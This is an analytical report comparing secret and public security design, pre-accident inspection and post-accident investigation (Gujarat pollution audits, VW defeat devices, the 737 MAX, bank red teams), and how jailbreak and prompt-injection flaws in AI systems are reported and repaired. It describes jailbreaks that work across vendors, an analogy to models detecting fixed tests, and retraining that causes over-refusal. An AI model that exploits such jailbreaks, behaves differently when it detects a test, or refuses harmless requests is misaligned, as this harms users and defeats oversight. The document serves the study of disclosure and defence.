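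The table is biased against secrecy, because people hear about a secret design mainly when somebody breaks it. Outsiders can't count a secret cipher that has protected an army for forty years, because they have no record of it. They got a rare chance to check a secret design in 1998, when the NSA declassified Skipjack, a cipher it had developed privately. They soon found a theoretical attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. Evidently, an organisation with enough experts can design a sound cipher in secret. The makers of radios, car keys and voting machines had less expertise or, in TETRA's case, other aims.

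Export policy, not secrecy, caused the weakness in TEA1, but secrecy kept buyers from noticing it. Some AI developers may likewise be keeping quiet about limitations that their customers would want to know about.

In these cases, secrecy failed to keep determined people out of at least two widely used products, and the outsiders who got in found serious problems the makers had missed or left alone. The cases also show that a public contest can lead people to find such problems when the discovery does little harm. They don't prove that secret designs are weaker on average.

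AI developers can copy only part of this. A cipher has a short specification and an exact goal, so cryptographers can agree on whether an attack beats it. Products can also swap one cipher for another that does the same job. After the December discoveries, NIST (2026) could tell organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum standards because the contest had already produced some. Replacement is still slow. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and that NIST is considering an earlier retirement date for older methods. Unlike a cipher, a trained model has no agreed replacement. Its successor behaves differently in many ways and may share the weakness.

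A model also has nothing quite like a key, a small secret that the developer could change if somebody stole the model's parameters. Publishing a capable model's parameters may also give an attacker dangerous abilities, which publishing a cipher does not. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a poor argument for releasing every model, but it applies better to the safeguards around one. A filter that works only while attackers don't know its rules has the same weakness as Megamos Crypto, and so does an assistant whose safety depends on keeping its operator's instructions secret. Microsoft's bounty rules don't treat the exposure of such instructions as a vulnerability, which makes sense only if nothing important depends on hiding them.

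California's voting machine review is a closer precedent for AI than the AES contest. The makers did not have to publish their code. Instead, reviewers they had not chosen read it in private, and the state published the main findings. The state could also bar counties from using the machines. The review's main flaw was that it came after Californians had already voted on them.

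## How do inspection before an accident and investigation after it compare?

California examined its voting machines only after people had voted on them. Regulators in other industries inspect earlier, and a few have chosen at random which sites to inspect or which auditor to send. Because those choices were random, researchers can measure how much harm inspection prevents. The evidence on accident investigation is weaker and comes mostly from individual cases.

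### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many of the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to measure its pollution three times a year and report the results to the state's pollution board. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an average audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

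In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the board at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, they chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings were paid more.

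Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect their readings to be checked. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in smoke just under the legal limit, according to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
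| Particles in smoke just under the legal limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Any pollutant that the auditor wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but when engineers measured, 59% exceeded it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the reform did more than attract honest firms.

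About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it heavily. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have changed little if the plants had expected the board to ignore them.

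The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Reported pollution rose sharply when they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

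More inspection of the same kind achieved much less. In a companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled how often the board's own inspectors visited some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Random selection had worked well for assigning auditors, but it was a poor way to choose plants because the board was already sending inspectors up to ten times a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimate that an inspection the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

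Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in January 2015, but not the repeat visits. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still checking the audits on paper four years later. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but the effect of random assignment without repeat measurements is unknown.

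### Workplace inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. The inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

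Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that injuries stayed lower for at least five years after an inspection, the longest period the team studied. He put the savings in medical costs and lost earnings at very roughly $230,000 per inspection. The team counted insurance claims instead of relying on employers' injury logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. It found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or closed more often. Its estimate of the effect on sales was too rough to rule out a loss of 8%.

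The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they built a comparison group by matching employers on industry, region and size. Because this was not quite a randomised trial, the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme with complete lottery records. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, and the results were weaker. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery selected and by 4% at those inspectors actually visited. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

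In a later paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The earlier estimate was 0.8 injuries over about four years. One reason for the gap may be that inspectors visited 24% of the losing workplaces within three years anyway, which hides part of the effect unless researchers adjust for it. However, the team had published its plan for the earlier analysis in advance, which left less room to choose a method that gave a striking result. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate. These figures exclude what employers spent on repairs.

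These studies do not compare inspection with investigation. Workplaces that lost the lottery could still be inspected after an accident or a complaint, as happens in about half of American workplace inspections. The federal trial therefore measured what inspection beforehand adds to a system that already responds to accidents and complaints.

Levine also explained why the value of inspections after accidents is hard to measure. Suppose a factory that averages five injuries a year has ten in an unlucky year, and an inspector comes. If it has five again the next year, the inspector seems to have halved the injuries, although they would probably have fallen anyway. A fair test would have to withhold inspectors from some workplaces that had just had serious accidents, which few governments would accept.

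Past accidents still help inspectors decide where to look. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

### Diesel cars that behaved well in the laboratory

Before Volkswagen could sell a diesel car, the model had to pass an emissions test. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a speed pattern that every carmaker knew in advance. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software cut them back, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

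The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed this by accident while trying to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test three cars sold in America, and the team drove them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the limit by 15 to 40 times in highway driving.

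According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, the team tested the cars between March and May 2013 and delivered its final report in May 2014. Volkswagen disputed the results and announced a voluntary recall in December that did not solve the problem. Its engineers admitted the cheating to California's air regulator on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. By then regulators had repeated the tests and were threatening to withhold approval for the next year's models.

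The team could test the cars without Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it. But it needed a regulator that could stop sales, since Volkswagen had resisted a university for more than a year. The official inspection failed because Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve. Fixed tests of AI models have the same weakness if a model can detect them.

Europe began to require road tests in 2017, but older cars remained in use. ICCT researchers later examined about 1,400 laboratory tests that government authorities had run on diesels from before the change. Emissions were suspiciously high in 85% of the tests on one generation of cars and 77% of those on the next. ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions were still on the road in Europe and Britain ten years after the scandal. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, so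 some of these cars may be legal. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have gone to buyers of new cars and people who breathe the air around them, while the old cars largely stayed as they were.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in America. Congress lets the FAA delegate some of the checks to the manufacturer's employees, and Boeing's employees did some of them for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

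In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing another 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed repeated failures by Boeing and the FAA. The causes it listed included pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment, and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Good Morning America quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying of the certification, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died."

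As in Gujarat, the people who checked the product depended on its maker for their living. Delegation has a practical case, though, because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could hardly hire enough experts to repeat their work. The FAA has delegated checks in some form for decades, during which flying became much safer. Delegation also doesn't explain everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee did not endorse it.

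The response to the first crash also failed, but only after the investigation had produced the important information. Within ten days of that crash, Boeing and the FAA knew enough to warn pilots about false sensor readings. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only in March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157 people.

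### Red teams in banks

Banks can't wait for a disaster to learn about their computer security, because one successful attack might stop payments for millions of people. Since 2014, British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods. The testers work on the systems customers are using, so they find what an attacker would find. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says the scheme is meant to let firms and regulators understand weaknesses and act on them.

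The EU made similar tests compulsory for its most important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. These firms must have their live systems tested at least every three years, and authorities approve what each test covers. The largest banks must use outside testers. After each test, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems.

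In both schemes the bank pays the testers, and payment by the inspected party was part of the problem in Gujarat. But a red team, unlike a pollution auditor, shows its skill by breaking in, and would look unlucky or incompetent if it found nothing. The authorities also follow the test, and it has no pass mark, so a bank can't buy a pass. A bank could still try to hire a weak team or keep its worst systems out of the test, so the rules on testers' qualifications and the test's scope matter.

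The tests keep finding basic problems. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the latest round again found late security updates and weak controls over who can log in. Some problems may recur because different rounds test different banks. But the regulators also warned, in a passage quoted in Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, a bank might close the one account a red team broke into without asking why that account had so much access.

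Other banks can now learn from the tests too, because the regulators have begun to publish the common findings. They used to share results only with the firms they tested, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) calls the scheme highly effective, but the Bank helps run it, and neither regulator has published a comparison of attacks on tested and untested banks. A fair comparison would be difficult because the tested banks are the most important ones, so criminals probably attack them more anyway.

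Regulators also prepare for attacks that succeed. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms would cope with a serious disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also planning an exercise in which the authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once.

### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

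Aviation has the best-developed system for learning from accidents. Under an international agreement that covers almost every country, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent other accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so they can criticise the FAA. They have access to the wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts but do not write the conclusions. American courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know.

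The board can only recommend changes. The FAA must answer each recommendation within 90 days, but it may refuse. This separation keeps investigators from judging their own rules, but it also leaves some good advice unused.

Crashes are too rare and too deadly to be the only source of lessons. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

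The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975 so that such warnings would spread. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

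These conditions give pilots a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one, and pilots have sent in well over a million reports. But the number of reports can't show how common a danger is, because it also depends on who knows about the scheme and who fears a penalty, and crews don't report mistakes they never noticed.

An incomplete report contributed to the first 737 MAX crash. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft and met the same fault. They switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention switching off the motor or the stall warning that had sounded for most of the flight. As a result, the mechanics did not find the real problem, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with it.

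Near-miss reports from AI companies would need similar protection, but developers would also worry about competitors and investors. An AI near miss may be harder to notice than nearly hitting a hill.

### How many accidents are affordable

The case for inspecting first depends on how much each accident costs and how many will happen before somebody acts. Suppose a technology has n dangerous defects, each of which would cause a accidents, at a cost of D each, before investigators understood it and the maker fixed it. An inspection programme that finds a share q of the defects, and gets them fixed, is worth its cost K if

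q × n × a × D > K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 defects, that each would cause one accident, and that a $100 million programme finds half of them. If an accident costs $1 million, the programme prevents $10 million of harm, so it would be cheaper to wait and investigate. If an accident costs $1 billion, the programme prevents $10 billion of harm and would be worthwhile even if it found only one defect.

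Slow follow-up raises a. For the flaw in the 737 MAX, a was 2, but by the FAA's estimate it might have been about 16 without a fix. Poor follow-up also makes inspection less valuable, because a defect that inspectors find but nobody repairs adds nothing to q.

AI failures fall at both ends of this range. A company can learn from an assistant that gets meeting times wrong, because each mistake does little harm and there will be plenty of them. The theft from Binance cost $6.3 billion the first time it happened. Investigation also requires somebody to notice the accident, and an assistant that leaks a document may leave no sign that it did. Waiting for incidents is therefore a poor way to learn about failures that are very harmful or hard to see. But inspectors of a new technology have few past accidents to guide them, so they would waste some of their effort, as Gujarat's random inspectors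 did.

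## What happens when someone reports a flaw in an AI system?

Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone fixes it. For an AI system, the fix usually starts with a report, which can fail in more ways than a report about ordinary software. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets three companies' models to give detailed help with a serious crime. One company runs a popular chatbot. Another supplies its model to businesses that build their own products on it. The third is an open-weight developer, so anyone can download its model's parameters.

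These companies are invented, but such jailbreaks exist. In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two jailbreaks that worked on several AI services. CyberMaterial's *AI Vulnerabilities Found in Major Platforms* (2025) lists platforms from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among those affected.

### Showing that there is a flaw

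The researcher has to explain which rule the models broke. For ordinary software, the CVE system defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The jailbreak leaks nobody's data, alters no records and leaves the service running. It breaks only the company's policy on what its model should refuse, and these policies differ between companies.

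*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates this point with two models. Meta published a long document on the intended uses and limits of its Llama 2 model. Mistral, a French developer, published only a sparse one for a model that it expected others to adapt and build into their own systems. An output that violates Meta's stated policy may therefore not break any promise Mistral made. In the invented case, the chatbot company might admit that its model broke the rules. The supplier might reply that its customers should add their own safeguards, and the open-weight developer might reply that it never promised any.

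The researcher also has to show that the jailbreak works. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once can fail the next time. Suppose the jailbreak succeeds in 20% of attempts. If a company's staff try it three times, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that they see it fail every time and perhaps close the report. An attacker who tries it 20 times succeeds at least once with a probability of

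1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

It is hard to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is from a screenshot of one success, or how safe the model is from a few failures to reproduce it. Even if a jailbreak works in 4 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 6% to 44%.

Companies can set a minimum success rate to screen out attacks that succeed only by chance. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent through planted text only if they work at least half the time. That rule would exclude an attack that hijacks one in ten agents that read a web page, even though it could harm many users if the page is popular.

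Cattell and colleagues add that people expect machine learning systems to make some mistakes. A report that one unwanted email got past a spam filter is of little use to the filter's maker, but a report of a repeatable method for getting any email through is valuable. A good jailbreak report therefore includes a method, a set of samples and a success rate.

The model may also change before anyone checks the report. Companies update the models they host and don't always show users a version number. If the jailbreak stops working a week later, the researcher can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or an unrelated update made the jailbreak fail.

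### Finding somewhere to send the report

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that build AI products. They found none for 96 (36%), not even an email address for security problems. They may have missed a few channels, but they searched at least three kinds of source for each company, and someone with a flaw to report would probably struggle to find those channels too.

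Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. About half of the companies that provide models mentioned it, and only 8% of them had no channel, compared with 68% of platforms for data science and machine learning. Our researcher can therefore probably find an address for each of the three developers, but may find none for a small company that built a product on the supplier's model. The researcher may not even know which products use that model, because companies don't always disclose whose model they use.

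A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy when it fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. Piao and colleagues found 115 companies whose policies did not mention AI. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about AI.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. They identified five problems, the first being that the right channel was hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Reporters also had trouble telling which flaws each system accepted, and the systems categorised flaws differently.

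The third problem was that the forms asked for very different information. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Fourth, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

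The last problem concerns material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, whether real or generated. A researcher who attaches such an image as evidence may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 forms included any guidance on this.

If the three companies in the example were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the researcher would have to fill in between 17 and 23 required fields, depending on which of OpenAI's two forms applied. That would hardly stop someone who had spent weeks on a jailbreak, but the burden grows with the number of recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If the researcher gives up after reporting to the first company, users of all the others remain exposed.

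### One report for everyone affected

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected by a flaw. FLARE-AI, the software Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, does some of this.

A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process ends and the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

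The reporter then names the systems that have the flaw. For our jailbreak, the software would suggest sending the report to the three developers and to suitable coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the software sends them all the same report by email or through a direct connection, in a standard format that their own software can read and sort. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which would attract attackers. But every additional recipient can leak an unfixed flaw, so a reporter has some reason to keep the list short.

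Once software has delivered the report, someone has to work out who else has the problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC plan to review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says they can also issue CVE identifiers.

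A CVE identifier works well for a data leak from a named product, such as the one Aim found in Copilot, but less well for a jailbreak. This is partly because of how the CVE system defines a vulnerability and partly because an entry should tell users which products and versions are affected. A hosted chatbot may have no visible version, and once its developer has changed it, outsiders can't reproduce the problem. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVEs for machine learning systems. One was for an email filter that revealed enough about its scoring for attackers to build a copy, and the other involved a language model that attackers could use to run their own code. Even so, a shared identifier for our jailbreak would help the three companies and their customers know they were discussing the same flaw.

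FLARE-AI has had little documented use. In the summer of 2025, security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the developers then changed confusing terms and added missing options. Zhu and colleagues released the system on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They do not appear to have published a count of reports since then. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

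Weeks later, in August 2026, the Linux Foundation presented another platform, SAFE, which is meant to help the whole industry learn from AI incidents and near misses, according to *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026). If the two systems don't exchange reports, a researcher who finds a flaw will have one more place to consider reporting it.

### Why vendors turn jailbreaks away

Each company that receives a report decides whether it is in scope, meaning whether the company's programme accepts that kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly included or excluded each kind.

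| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the 14 cases where a policy took a position on it, and jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of 11 cases. With so few cases, two or three companies could change these percentages noticeably. The percentages also exclude the large majority of the 264 companies, whose policies mention neither.

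Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that violate familiar security goals or let someone steal their models, but they are less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Yet public complaints are often about what models say. Piao and colleagues examined 320 recorded incidents involving companies in their sample and found that 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident records rely heavily on news reports, so they probably overstate the share of visible harms and understate quiet data theft.

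Companies give several reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five excluded results that researchers could not reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said no direct fix was possible. Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session.

Google's argument is sound when somebody tricks a chatbot into swearing. It is much weaker for the jailbreak in our example, because the victim of the crime was not part of the session. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, groups universal jailbreaks with security vulnerabilities because people could use them to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Stanford CRFM argues more broadly that AI systems already harm people, for instance through bad mental health advice and non-consensual sexual images, and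 that more people will suffer without independent researchers' help.

Asking for enough samples to estimate a success rate addresses the objection about reproducibility. The objection about repair is harder to answer. OpenAI told researchers that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Piao and colleagues reply that companies are then selling products they admit they can never fully fix. Reports are still useful, because a company that can't remove the cause of a flaw may be able to block the most dangerous uses or warn its customers.

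OpenAI has made some concessions to its critics. Its safety bounty, launched in March 2026, still excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine, but OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. In 2026 OpenAI also announced that a private programme pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

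A company can also accept reports without paying for them. Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including GitHub, Dropbox and OpenAI, that sent AI problems to a separate form or address without offering a reward. They recommend that companies at least track reports of harmful content and let outside researchers study the data, even if they don't treat such content as a vulnerability. That seems a reasonable minimum. Paying for every reworded jailbreak would be expensive and might improve little, but a company that refuses to receive these reports will not notice when a dangerous method starts to spread.

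### Appealing against a refusal

In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI about a way to get past ChatGPT's restrictions on what it would write about the subjects of a picture. OpenAI replied the same day that this kind of flaw was outside its programme. The Zero Day Initiative published an advisory rating its severity 6.5 out of 10. Although both organisations had plenty of experience with vulnerabilities, they could not settle whether this was one.

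Cattell and colleagues propose a process for such disputes, called coordinated flaw disclosure. It begins with a fuller version of the model card, a document that many developers already publish. The card would state the model's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. Everyone would then use the card as the policy for judging a report.

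The researcher submits samples and the outputs the model should not have produced. The company checks whether the samples support the complaint and whether the behaviour violates the model card. If it rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to a panel of independent experts. The company can show the panel confidential evidence, for example that the researcher picked unusual samples and that the model does well on a representative set. Accepted flaws go into a public list modelled on CVE. The panel can also recommend publishing a problem outside the card's scope if its potential impact is large enough.

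The weakness is that the company writes the card, so it could declare jailbreaks a known problem and win every appeal. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a rule that a use enters the scope once it becomes widespread, even if the company never planned for it. A very permissive card would also have some value as a warning. If the supplier in our example wrote that its model has no protection against jailbreaks, its customers would know to add some.

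In August 2024 the process was tested at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with a model card, a developer that answered reports and an independent panel. According to Longpre and colleagues, the trial showed that the process is feasible. But a company that takes part in a public exercise has already agreed to listen. A harder test would be a company that had just rejected a report about its main product, and the proposed panel could not make that company fix anything.

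### What a repair changes

A company can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a few lines of code, because the jailbreak comes from what the model has learned. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, an earlier version of the same proposal, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) observe that similar models share such design failures and that current technology may offer no solution. This explains how one jailbreak can work on three companies' models and why companies tend to give such reports low priority.

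The quickest repair is often a filter, a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. The model can still produce the dangerous text, but less of it reaches users. Filters also make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 use the jailbreak, and its new filter catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless requests. Each day it would stop 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. The company could loosen the filter to block fewer harmless requests, but more dangerous ones would get through.

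A company can also retrain the model to refuse the researcher's samples and similar requests. This takes longer than adding a filter, and the model may learn to refuse only the original wording and still answer the same request in another form. It may also start refusing harmless questions on the same subject. The flaw can return in a later version, so Cattell and colleagues want companies to keep the samples from every accepted report and automatically test each new version on them.

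Transluce keeps back some of its attack samples so that it can later check whether a developer has repaired the general problem. If the check used samples the developer had trained on, the model could pass by having memorised them, even if similar attacks still worked.

If an assistant can take actions, the company can restrict which ones it is allowed to take. This limits the damage an attacker can do, although the attacker can still mislead the model. An assistant that can't send anything to outsiders can't easily leak a file to them, even if it follows instructions in a malicious email. Cline went further and removed the vulnerable agent altogether. Narrower permissions don't help against the jailbreak in our example, however, because the text itself is dangerous.

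A company can't easily tell when any of these repairs is finished. If retraining cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 10% and the company then tests it ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that every attempt fails and the flaw appears to be gone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 failed attempts in a row, and that result would cover only the wording it tested.

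Companies may therefore promise gradual progress instead of announcing a fix. In its statement on the two jailbreaks of April 2025, which CERT/CC published, the Chinese developer DeepSeek promised to keep improving its model's protections. That may describe the work honestly, but it gives users no date after which they can consider the problem solved.

Businesses that build on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, so they can only add filters, reduce permissions or wait for the supplier to fix it. If the supplier releases a repaired version, each business has to check that its own product still works before switching. The jailbreak may therefore remain usable in some products long after the supplier has closed the report.

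### Copies that nobody can recall

The open-weight developer has the least control. People who have downloaded a model can keep using and sharing it even after the developer releases a better version. They can also leave out any filter the developer publishes with it, or retrain the model to stop refusing so that they don't need a jailbreak.

A report about an open-weight model does little to stop a determined criminal who already has a copy. It mainly helps honest businesses that run the model for their customers, since they can install a filter or move to a new version. But they have to hear about the flaw first, and the developer may not know who they are. Sites that host model files can put a warning on the download page, but someone who has already downloaded the model may never see it.

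### What to publish, and when

The researcher still has to decide whether to publish the jailbreak. The chatbot company may have a filter within days, but the supplier's customers may need months, and old copies of the open-weight model will never be fixed. A researcher who waits for every fix will never publish, but publishing everything as soon as the first company finishes would let attackers use the jailbreak on the other two models.

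Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Transluce generally reports these vulnerabilities to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same problem.

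Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation and deception by a model, and most other weaknesses in its safeguards. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing one. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make the fix in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, a private warning could help the company's reputation more than its users, because publicity may lead some of them to choose a safer product while giving criminals nothing useful.

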